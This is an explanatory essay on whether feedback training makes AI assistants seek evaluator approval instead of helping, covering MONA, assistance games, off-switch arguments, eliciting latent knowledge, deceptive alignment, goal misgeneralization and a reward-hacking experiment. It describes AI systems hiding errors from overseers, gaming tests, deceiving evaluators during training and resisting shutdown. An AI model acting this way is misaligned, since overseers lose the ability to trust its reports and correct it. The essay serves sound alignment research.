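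This complicates the case for judging advice after its consequences are visible. Shopping chatbots became much more honest when they were trained on ratings given after simulated purchases, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that such hindsight can reduce flattery within a single answer. But they warn that it also rewards plans that reach good-looking results in ways nobody understands. For future models more capable than people, they think it is safer to judge by foresight and deal with flattery by other means. Hindsight seems the better choice when the outcome is easy to check and hard to tamper with, as it was for the televisions in the shopping study.

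Consulting a better forecaster can cause the same problem. If the overseer asked a prediction market about the loan summaries, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would earn that reward.

### What MONA leaves alone, and what it costs

MONA uses approval only as a training signal, so its results don't show that anyone can build a model with Christiano's intended aim. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive to influence later states and rewards, but say that an incentive to manipulate the current approval remains, so the model still gains by misleading the overseer within a step. An assistant can hide the midnight flaw in a single report, which takes only one step, so MONA does nothing to discourage it. MONA also doesn't prevent a model from carrying out a longer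 deception for reasons of its own.

MONA can limit how far evaluator-pleasing behavior extends. Each step has to look good to the overseer on its own, so developers can choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge. More capable models may need very short steps, because they could do serious harm in a single longer one.

The drawback is that the model won't learn good plans that the overseer can't foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to find such a move. They prove that it can match the best possible policy if the overseer's forecasts are ideal, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the forecasts are based on that expert's play. Real forecasts may be much worse than either. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for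 current systems, because of this drawback and because today's models do limited damage.

In the box-pushing environment, the researchers also added random errors to a perfect forecast. Better forecasts made the intended behavior more consistent, but even with large errors, an agent allowed to optimize over more than one step could perform well without cheating. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original data that agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning ended up cheating 91.5 percent of the time. Agents trained with MONA and perfect forecasts never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect forecasts with ones from simple trained classifiers. The best of these agents never cheated either, but did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with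 about a million in the original experiment, so it may have learned too little to do the task or to cheat.

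## Treating feedback as evidence about what people want

Approval-directed agents still aim for somebody's approval, so they can gain from mistakes in that person's judgment. Stuart Russell and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, propose instead an agent that aims to serve people's preferences. It doesn't know at first what those preferences are, and it treats what people say and do as evidence about them. A thumbs-up is useful to this agent only as evidence of what people want, so one it got by trickery is of no use to it.

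### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a formal problem, which most researchers now call an assistance game. The original name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers what reward they are pursuing. A program that simply adopted that reward would be a poor helper. A robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning should learn to bring the owner coffee, but it shouldn't want coffee itself.

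An assistance game has two players, a human and a robot, who act in the same environment. At each step both receive the same reward,

$$R(s, a^H, a^R;\theta)$$

where $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the players' actions, and $\theta$ stands for the human's preferences. Only the human knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and revises it by Bayes' rule:

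$$P(\theta\mid\text{feedback})\;\propto\;P(\text{feedback}\mid\theta)\times P(\theta)$$

The last factor is what the robot believed beforehand. The factor before it models how people give feedback, by giving the probability that someone with those preferences would respond this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the players can do as well as possible even if the robot's choices depend only on the current state and its belief about $\theta$. Past praise then affects its choices only by changing that belief.

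The human and the robot share a reward, so the human has a reason to teach. In one of their examples, the human makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. Somebody working alone would make two paperclips. A robot that saw this would infer that the human prefers paperclips and make 90, for a total value of 47.84. If the human instead gives up 0.04 by making one of each, the robot infers that the human values them almost equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51.

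Training with a reward model also infers preferences from feedback. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assume that such a model can capture the user's intentions accurately enough for an agent to maximize the model's scores. The agent in an assistance game stays uncertain about what the user wants instead of treating its current estimate as the goal, so it can ask a question before acting when the answer might change what it should do.

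Even a hand-written reward function can be treated as evidence about what people want. In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and others proposed in 2017, the agent assumes that the designer chose the function because it led to good behavior in the situations the designer had in mind. If a robot built to cross grass and dirt encounters lava, the function doesn't show how good or bad lava is, so a cautious robot treats its value as unknown and goes around it.

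### Honest, rigged and misread feedback

Suppose the shop's assistant has to prepare the monthly accounts in layout A or layout B. It thinks the owner is 70 percent likely to want A and 30 percent likely to want B. It can ask the owner, and an honest reply is correct 90 percent of the time.

Without asking, the assistant should deliver A, and it will be right 70 percent of the time. If it asks and the owner replies "A", then

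$$P(\text{wants A}\mid\text{"A"})=\frac{0.9\times0.7}{0.9\times0.7+0.1\times0.3}=\frac{0.63}{0.66}\approx 95\%$$

If the owner replies "B", the chance that the owner wants B is 0.27/0.34, or about 79 percent. The assistant should follow the reply either way, and it will then be right 90 percent of the time.

The assistant could also rig the reply by telling the owner that people with a good eye for figures always choose A. Suppose this flattery works on everyone. An owner who wants B is then just as likely to reply "A" as one who wants A, so the reply carries no information. An assistant that understands this remains 70 percent confident that the owner wants A, delivers A and is right 70 percent of the time. That is 20 percentage points lower than if it had asked honestly, so it has no reason to rig the reply.

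An assistant whose only goal was to hear its proposal of A approved would reach the opposite conclusion and flatter the owner, because honest owners approve A 66 percent of the time and flattered owners always do.

If the preference-serving assistant falsely believes that flattered replies are as reliable as honest ones, it will apply the formula to the reply "A" and become 95 percent sure of A without good reason.

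| Reply "A" was | Assistant's confidence in A afterwards | How often this way of asking leads to the right layout |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 95% | 90% |
| Rigged, and the assistant knows it | 70% | 70% |
| Rigged, but the assistant thinks it honest | 95% | 70% |

If the assistant asks three times and counts each flattered reply as fresh evidence, it becomes 99.9 percent sure.

If a system's model of feedback wrongly treats flattered and honest replies as equally reliable, the system has no reason to avoid flattery and will flatter whenever that is quicker. It can therefore behave like a feedback-maximizer even if approval isn't its objective. Treating feedback as evidence guards against this only if $P(\text{feedback}\mid\theta)$, the model of how people give feedback, is right.

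### Why behavior doesn't reveal preferences by itself

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that watching people isn't enough to get that model right. The paper describes a person as a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer can learn at most the resulting behavior, $p(R)$, and many different pairs of $p$ and $R$ produce the same behavior.

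Suppose the shop owner pays suppliers late every month. The owner may want to pay on time but keep forgetting, or may want to hold on to the cash and be good at it. The owner may want nothing in particular and act from habit, or may even hate holding on to cash but reliably do the opposite of what they want. Each of these explanations can fit all the owner's past and future payments, so observing more payments won't show which one is right.

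Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that here the simplest explanations include absurd ones. For example, we can explain any record of behavior by assuming that the person plans perfectly and values doing exactly those things. This takes only a short program, while a realistic account of human biases takes a much longer one. And reversing both the wants and the planner in a correct account gives another explanation of the same behavior, with about the same complexity but the opposite preferences.

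They conclude that designers have to add "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which can't come from observation alone. People must already share many such assumptions, since they mostly agree about when somebody is making a mistake. If the owner says "I forgot again", it is reasonable to assume that this is usually true, and that would rule out most of the strange accounts. But a wrong assumption would be hard to notice, because an agent that had mistaken the owner's forgetfulness for a preference could still predict every late payment correctly.

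### Learning rules that an agent can steer

A Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs can't expect to become surer of A on average. An honest question leaves the shop's assistant 95 percent sure of A with probability 0.66 and 21 percent sure with probability 0.34, which averages to the original 70 percent. If the assistant misreads flattery, it ends up 95 percent sure every time. If it could foresee that, and A were easier to deliver well, it could use flattery to choose its own instructions.

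*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process "riggable" if the agent's actions can change what it will learn on average. In the paper's example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. A banking career gives a reward of 10 and a medical career gives 1. If the child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child asks the mother.

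The child would ask the mother even at a loss. Suppose asking her takes away 1 point whatever the career. A future banker then gets 9 instead of 10, and a future doctor gets 0 instead of 1. The child still asks her, because 9 as a banker is better than 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with a riggable learning process can choose actions that are sure to lower its reward under every reward function the agent is considering.

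Keeping the average fixed isn't enough to prevent manipulation. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent's goal is to win with that color. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal so that it has to lose. The agent is still equally likely to want White or Black to win, but it will choose the reversal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

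The stronger condition requires the process to be "uninfluenceable", meaning that the right reward depends only on facts outside the agent's control and feedback merely reveals those facts. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one meets this condition. Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by using the reward the agent would have learned under some fixed default policy. The agent then has to work out what people would have told it if it had followed that policy.

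Assistance games meet the condition by definition because $\theta$ is fixed at the start, but real preferences may not be fixed. If the owner had never thought about layouts before the assistant brought them up, the conversation partly creates the preference that the assistant is supposed to discover, and there may have been no earlier preference for it to learn.

### When the agent stops deferring

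"The Off-Switch Game" uses an assistance game to argue that an agent uncertain about what people want would let them switch it off. In the game, the agent can act, shut itself down, or announce its plan and let a person decide.

Suppose the shop's assistant is 70 percent sure that the owner wants to drop a supplier. Dropping the supplier is worth 10 if so and −20 if not. Going ahead has an expected value of 1. If the owner can stop the plan and always judges correctly, deferring is worth 7. If the owner judges correctly only 90 percent of the time, deferring is still worth 5.7. In general, when the assistant's confidence is $p$ and the owner is right 90 percent of the time,

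$$\text{go ahead}=30p-20, \qquad \text{defer}=11p-2$$

The assistant therefore defers until it is about 94.7 percent sure. One misread compliment raised its confidence in layout A from 70 to 95.5 percent, so the same mistake here would be just enough to make it stop deferring.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a more general version of the problem. An agent facing a fully rational person never disables its off switch, but if the person makes mistakes, the agent leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Garber and colleagues have since shown that an agent with private information may resist shutdown even when it shares the person's goals.

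Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a deeper objection in *updated deference*. The agent could instead avoid being switched off, observe people until it has nothing more to learn, and then act on the result. By then it has "fully updated". It may still be uncertain, but it expects no further evidence, so it averages over the remaining possibilities and behaves as if it had a fixed goal. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to resist being switched off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the creators of the off-switch game recognized a version of this problem, in which an agent with other sources of the same information may prefer to disable the switch, learn, and only then decide.

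This matters most if the agent learns the wrong preferences. An agent that had learned the right ones might serve people well by carrying on when somebody mistakenly tried to stop it. But an agent with the wrong model of feedback would be just as confident, and people would need to be able to switch it off.

Russell and Yudkowsky discussed the point in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). The post describes an AI that is certain people want a universe full of paperclips and unsure only about the color. Russell objected that an agent could become certain of something so wrong only if its designers had ruled out the truth from the start. He added that a small error could be harmless, since people who got 99.9 percent of the attainable value would still be far better off than on their own. Yudkowsky replied that any learning rule we now know how to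 state would converge on values far from people's real ones.

Russell's objection works against the paperclip example, but an agent can also go wrong when its starting belief is sensible. The shop's assistant began by giving B a 30 percent chance, and three misread replies reduced that to less than 0.1 percent. Designers would have to avoid ruling out the true preferences and also give the agent a roughly accurate model of feedback. Nobody has shown how accurate that model would have to be for a very capable agent.

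### What people can't see

People usually see only part of what an agent does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that installs software while a person reads the log, from which the agent can suppress error messages. If the person takes a silent log as a fairly good sign, training on their ratings rewards hiding errors, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. If the person distrusts silence too much, training can reward filling the log with proof of success that the person would rather not read. They call this overjustification.

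An agent that shares the person's goals may do the reverse. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which the installation works half the time and logging is off. The person can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it has an expected value of −0.5, so the person does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only when it will work, for an average of 0.5. The best assistant therefore reveals its failures. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to obscure anything to get the best result.

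With private information or a fallible person, however, even an assistant that perfectly shares the person's goals may have reasons to hide things. They give examples of three:

- **Passing on what it knows.** The person is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which are compatible. If it can't say so, it removes the others from the list.
- **Finding out what the person prefers.** The assistant makes two similar computers look like different kinds, to see which kind the person picks.
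- **Preventing mistakes.** The person can compare two options using a full manual or a short summary, and chooses less reliably when the options look close. In their example, the summary gives an expected value of about 3.93 and the manual about 3.86.

The first is fairly harmless, since a person who knows what the assistant is doing learns more from the shortened list. The second is ordinary deception for a good cause, and anyone who discovered it would struggle to distinguish it from deception for a bad one. In theory, free and perfect communication between the person and the assistant removes the first two reasons, but Emmons and colleagues doubt that real communication will be that good.

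Lang and colleagues also tested whether it helps to model what the person can see. In four small simulated cases, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the person's limited view found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback didn't determine the right answer. In the case where it failed, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so no amount of feedback could show how much the person minded the suppression.

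When the feedback determines the right answer, a small error in the model of the person's beliefs provably causes only a small error in the inferred reward. This is some reassurance about using imperfect models of people, but it doesn't apply to things that no feedback can reveal.

### An assistant for more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only with about twenty possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, based on the block-building game Minecraft. Only the human player sees the blueprint of a house. Each block that the human or the assistant places or removes correctly earns both of them a point, and each mistake loses them both one.

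With a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts the blueprint and the human's next moves, and a search procedure uses those predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

The researchers compared it with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, first with a simulated human and then with real people:

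| Assistant | Building actions by the simulated human | Share of the house built by the assistant | Helpfulness according to real people (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Imitation of an expert | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. If it built walls too high and the person removed a block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

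The choice of simulated human also mattered. Models of people as nearly perfect builders predicted real people's actions badly and finished houses much too fast. For training, the researchers chose a model that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people. They didn't compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on ratings, partly because it is hard to rate a single action, such as a step to the left. The results show that assistance games can produce useful helpers in a complex setting, but not that these helpers are less prone to pleasing an evaluator.

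Later work has moved toward conversation. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the assistant chooses clarifying questions by how much it expects the answers to improve its decisions. To make the test more realistic, the researchers used a simulated user that differed from the assistant's internal model of the user. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods that provably let a human and an assistant learn to do at least 63 percent as well as the best possible pair, apart from a shortfall per round that shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$ over $T$ rounds. Halving the shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds, or 4 times as many if the two agree on a code beforehand.

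General-purpose language models don't yet track their uncertainty very well. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) tested how well models from the GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 families worked out which task a user had in mind. Larger models ranked the right task higher, but their confidence wasn't consistently more reliable. The larger Qwen model was confidently wrong in 17.9 percent of cases on one set of tasks and 16.8 percent on another, compared with 4.8 and 7.4 percent for the smaller one. The GPT-5.4 models usually committed to an answer after one to three turns, and their uncertainty barely fell during the conversation. Deference depends on an agent knowing when it might be wrong, so better guesses are a poor basis for it when the agent's confidence is unreliable.

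### How the evaluator comes back

An assistance game describes an agent that already aims to serve people's preferences. Developers would still have to produce one.

The researchers built much of AssistanceZero's aim into the program, which searches for the actions that will earn the most reward given the blueprint it predicts. During training, the reward was calculated from the actual blueprint, so there was no judge to please. The researchers could do this because they had picked the houses and knew $\theta$ in every game, but nobody has a blueprint of what a shop owner wants.

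Large language models are an even harder case, because their aims come from training and developers can't write them in. Astral Codex Ten also reported a disagreement about this. Critics said nobody knows how to put uncertainty about human preferences into a model trained by gradient descent. Russell answered that this is true only of systems based on deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people can program.

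For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a different approach. Developers would write descriptions of many tasks and have one language model play a user who wants one of them done. After the conversation, a second language model would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score from the judge. For programming, the judge could be a set of tests that the user never sees.

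This would remove an important incentive to mislead people into accepting wrong answers, since doing so would no longer raise the assistant's reward. The assistant also couldn't gain by talking the user into a different goal, because the description exists before the conversation starts. But a judge would still decide the reward. Wherever the judge misread a description, a model that worked out what the judge would accept would outscore one that did what the user wanted. The higher-scoring model could ask the same clarifying questions and be just as careful about uncertainty, but it would be uncertain about what the judge would accept rather than what the user wanted.

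Cotra's argument therefore applies again if developers produce the agent by rewarding approved outputs. The assistance game does make the judge's job easier, because the judge only has to compare the result with a description written in advance, rather than ask someone the assistant may have persuaded what the user wants. With a blueprint or thorough hidden tests, the judge might almost never get this wrong, and the two models would then earn almost the same reward.

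## Why perfect agreement in training leaves the motive open

If the evaluator scores every training output correctly, Cotra's argument no longer gives reason to expect training to favor a model that seeks approval, because that argument relies on the evaluator's mistakes. But correct scores don't favor a model that wants to help, either.

### The same outputs earn the same reward

In the thousand-program example, an assistant that always disclosed its flaws and one that hid only the flaws the evaluator would miss tied at 950 once the evaluator caught every flaw.

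In general, let $h(x)$ be the output that a model aiming to help gives to a prompt $x$, and $e(x)$ the output of a model aiming for approval. The reward $r$ depends only on the prompt and the output. Therefore, if

$$h(x)=e(x)\quad\text{for every training prompt } x,$$

then

$$r(x,h(x))=r(x,e(x))\quad\text{for every training prompt } x.$$

Two models with different motives score the same if they give the same outputs on every training prompt, or the same probability to each output if they choose partly at random. This holds for any evaluator that judges only outputs, however expert. Waiting to see the consequences doesn't help, because identical outputs have identical consequences. A longer training run only adds more prompts on which the two models score the same.

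The direction of a weight update depends on the weights that produced the answer, so two models with different motives can receive different updates for the same answer. But if the answer scores above the baseline, both updates make it more likely, and neither has to change the motive behind it. Once a model gives the best answer every time, the updates stop.

### Internalized, corrigible and deceptive alignment

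*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes models that have an objective of their own and search for actions that achieve it. A model with a perfect training record might work this way. Training selects such a model for its actions, so its objective affects selection only through the actions it leads to.

In one of their examples, pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else lights it, and the reward depends only on the light. A model whose goal is light and a model whose goal is pressing buttons will both press the button as often as they can. A person studying the rewards could work out that they depend on the light, because they come only after the delay. But the model whose goal is pressing buttons gets just as much reward as the other, so training doesn't correct its mistaken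 goal.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model could end up doing what the reward function favors across a wide range of tasks:

- **Internalized alignment:** training adjusts the model's own objective until it matches the reward function.
- **Corrigible alignment:** the model learns what the reward function is, as it might learn any other fact, and its objective is to follow whatever that fact turns out to be.
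- **Deceptive alignment:** the model learns the same fact but has a different objective. It earns reward because it expects training to change it otherwise.

Deceptive alignment requires the model to care about what happens after the next update, to know that training is selecting it, and to expect the selection to end. For example, a robot on a small grid is rewarded for reaching corner A but wants to reach corner B. It will make five runs, and only the first two are training. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on both training runs, it can go to B on the other three. In training, it then behaves exactly like a robot that wants to reach A.

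A model that wants approval for its own sake has no separate category here, because if the reward is the evaluator's score, a model that wants high scores is aligned with the reward function. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that corrigible alignment with the reward function isn't necessarily alignment with what the programmers intended. The shop's assistant could have a perfect training record whether it learned to follow "whatever the evaluator is trying to measure" or "whatever the evaluator will approve".

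### Two reporters for one vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu explore a similar ambiguity in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). In their thought experiment, an AI protects a diamond in a vault by choosing among complicated sequences of actions. Part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera in the vault will show after each sequence. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor has to represent what is really happening, including any tampering with the camera.

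The developers want to use that information, so they add a "reporter" that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They train it on simple situations where people can be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters could answer every training question correctly. The "direct translator" translates the predictor's information into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

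| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and makes the camera show an old recording | The diamond | No | Yes |

Training contains only situations like the first two, because people couldn't label the third reliably. If people make mistakes in the labels, training favors the human simulator, which reproduces those mistakes. If they make none, the two reporters give the same answers, so their training error is the same. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one training would find.

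Developers could break the tie with a criterion other than accuracy. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to its thought experiment, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. This might favor the direct translator over a human simulator that uses only the actions and the video, but a simulator could also use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among situations consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary as required without being any more truthful.

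### An agent that ran past the coin

Such ties also arise in practice, and a network can settle on the wrong goal. In an early experiment, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned reward only for getting the coin, which is what the researchers wanted, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

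They call this "goal misgeneralization", meaning that an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. To find out what the goal was, they made the wall at the end of the level passable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, so it had learned to go right rather than to reach the wall.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.1 percent of them. A simple policy that only cycled through moves to the right got the coin in 55.5 percent, because it often ran into it by accident. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent may have done slightly better because it dodged monsters and lava.

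A little variety in training mostly solves the problem. Langosco and colleagues got much better results by placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. When the coin isn't always at the end, going right and getting the coin no longer earn the same reward.

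To separate helping from approval-seeking through reward, developers would need a training case in which the output that wins approval earns less reward than the output that helps. If the reward is the approval, no such case exists. Developers could have a second evaluator overrule the first, which would teach the model not to please the first. But a model that aims for whichever score counts would then try to please the second.

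Armstrong and colleagues found another way to break the tie. Their agent explored levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving reward, and formed two hypotheses about what it was supposed to do. The researchers then picked the right one from a pair of example images, and after further training the agent got the coin in 71.7 percent of levels. This worked because a person can easily see whether the player has reached a coin. But in the vault, the two reporters disagree only when the person looking at the picture is fooled.

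The coin experiment is limited evidence about motives in language models. The agent was a small network that learned to play from screen pixels, and it wasn't trying to please anyone. But the experiment does show that a reward function can be exactly right and still leave a competent agent with the wrong goal.

### Correct programs after suspicious reasoning

ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested whether a language model could learn to game tests from examples in which it never does so. (TurnTrout is Alex Turner.) Their procedure had four steps:

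1. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems together with some test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass all the tests only by treating the wrong case specially, which counted as gaming.
2. They added an instruction to pass the tests even if that meant special treatment, and warned that the model wouldn't be rewarded otherwise. It gamed the tests 28 percent of the time.
3. They sampled ten answers to each problem and threw out all those that gamed the tests, using an AI judge and their own inspection. They kept 146 answers.
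4. They deleted the instruction from the prompts and trained the model to produce these answers, including the reasoning written before each program.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model gamed the tests significantly more often than the original model. When the researchers left the prompts unchanged, training on answers without gaming lowered the rate. The increase therefore depended on removing the instruction and was not caused by the correct labels alone.

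ariana_azarbal and colleagues put the increase down to the reasoning. Half of the 146 answers mentioned the test cases in their reasoning, 32 percent stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20 percent noted that one of the tests was wrong. In one, the model considered adding a condition to get around the wrong test, then wrote the correct program anyway. When the prompt asks the model to pass the tests at any cost, such reasoning just follows instructions. Without that request, training teaches the model to think this way unprompted, and it then sometimes acts on the idea.

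Subliminal learning is a rival explanation. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers tell one model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes expresses a fondness for cats too, although the numbers contain no reference to them. Similarly, the correct programs might have carried a hidden trace of the instruction to game the tests.

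To check this, ariana_azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers, assuming that a subliminal effect wouldn't carry over to a different model. Gaming rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already gamed a lot. But in every model, training without the instruction led to more gaming than training with it. This suggests that the reasoning caused at least part of the effect. The researchers didn't train a model on the programs alone, which would have been a more direct test. In a later comment, ariana_azarbal wrote that suspicious reasoning and subliminal learning probably both contributed, and that nobody had fully separated their effects.

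*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* found that training on correct programs without the instruction produced nearly as much gaming as ordinary training on programs that all gamed the tests. This comparison is less clear than it looks because, as a commenter pointed out, the ordinary training kept the instruction, so it may mainly have taught the model to game tests when told to. The researchers say that their mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models game tests. They confirmed the mechanism only in this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it.

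The experiment also differs from the vault, where the two reporters give identical answers in training, so no evaluator of those answers could tell them apart. In the experiment, the suspicious reasoning was written out, and an evaluator that read it could have rejected many of the examples, but the labels covered only the programs. The result therefore shows that perfectly accurate scores can strengthen a habit they don't measure, but not that the model came to want approval. As another commenter noted, making a written line of reasoning more common isn't the same as strengthening whatever inside the model originally produced the answer.

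### Does it matter if the difference never shows?

Perfect agreement in training doesn't guarantee that two assistants will behave identically outside it. If it did, the shop would have no practical reason to care which one it had.

Suppose the assistant goes on to do 100,000 jobs for the shop, and the evaluator checks all but 100 and correctly judges every job it checks. If both assistants know which jobs it checks, they can differ only on the 100 it doesn't. The objection is nearly right if no single job can do much damage, because the problem is then small. But the problem can be serious if even one of those 100 jobs gives the assistant control of the shop's bank account.

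The thought experiments describe two failures that could not be predicted from the training records. The human simulator fails where the evaluation is wrong. It gives a false answer when the camera shows an old recording, because a person would believe the recording. The robot on the grid fails once evaluation is absent, going to the wrong corner on its last three runs because training has ended and can no longer change it.

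### Undetermined does not mean equally likely

Hubinger and colleagues conclude from the button and similar cases that when many objectives fit the same training data, most models that do well will have the wrong one, because only one of those objectives is intended.

The number of objectives that fit the training data determines how likely each one is only if training is equally likely to produce any of them, and there is no reason to assume that. For example, infinitely many curves pass through ten points on a straight line, but most methods of fitting a curve would still return the line.

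What a perfect record does tell an observer can be put exactly. Both motives predict the record equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds where they were:

$$\frac{P(\text{wants to help}\mid\text{record})}{P(\text{wants approval}\mid\text{record})}=\frac{P(\text{wants to help})}{P(\text{wants approval})}$$

Someone who thought beforehand that training was nine times as likely to produce a model that wants to help as one that wants approval should still think so afterwards, and someone who thought the reverse shouldn't change their mind either. The evaluator's accuracy is therefore no evidence against a model wanting approval, though the argument from perfect agreement doesn't show that a model probably does want it.

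In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the yellow gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Color and shape had predicted the reward equally well during training, so the preference for color must have come from the network, the way it learned or the images. Training may favor one motive just as strongly in language models when several earn the same reward. Which motive it favors depends on what is easy for the model to learn and what the model had already learned before the evaluator began scoring it.

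## Whether learned values track rewarded behavior or the evaluator

Alex Turner argues that a model usually comes to value the kind of thing it was doing when it earned reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), he says many people wrongly assume that smart models trained by reinforcement learning will aim for reward. If he is right, a model that an evaluator keeps rewarding for helping could end up caring about helping and hardly at all about the evaluator.

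### Reward as an update

Turner thinks the word "reward" is misleading because it suggests something pleasant that the model receives, and he proposes "cognition-updater" instead. In his example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. At those moments the AI is processing information about trash and cans, so each press strengthens habits like grabbing whatever looks like trash.

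If the AI later learns what the button does, Turner doubts that it would want to press the button itself. Pressing it would only make the AI more inclined to press buttons, and training has never strengthened any thought about getting updates. An AI that wants the trash put away even has a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it could replace that goal with another.

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For the shop's assistant, this would mean preferring full marks for a wrong sales total to no marks for a correct one. An agent can fit this definition without representing reward, whereas Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as requiring a representation of the evaluator. Turner expected intelligent agents to care about reward, but only as a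 weaker, secondary value.

### One update under two raters

Suppose one of three things decides whether the shop's assistant reports the midnight flaw. In 60 percent of its attempts it is concern for the shop, in 30 percent a habit of reporting no issues, and in 10 percent a prediction of what will score well. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a research note from 2026, uses a simple rule for this kind of competition:

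$$\Delta\theta_i=\alpha\,p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

Here $p_i$ is how often pattern $i$ decides, $r_i$ is the reward it earns, $\bar r$ is the average reward, and $\theta_i$ is an adjustable number that makes the pattern more common as it rises. As before, the careful rater gives 0.8 for disclosing the flaw and 0.2 for hiding it, while the hurried rater doesn't notice the hidden flaw and gives 0.4 and 0.8. With a step size of 1, a single update has these effects:

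| What decides the report | Before | After an update from the careful rater | After an update from the hurried rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the shop | 60% | 64.6% | 56.2% |
| Habit of reporting no issues | 30% | 25.6% | 33.2% |
| Prediction of what will score well | 10% | 9.8% | 10.6% |

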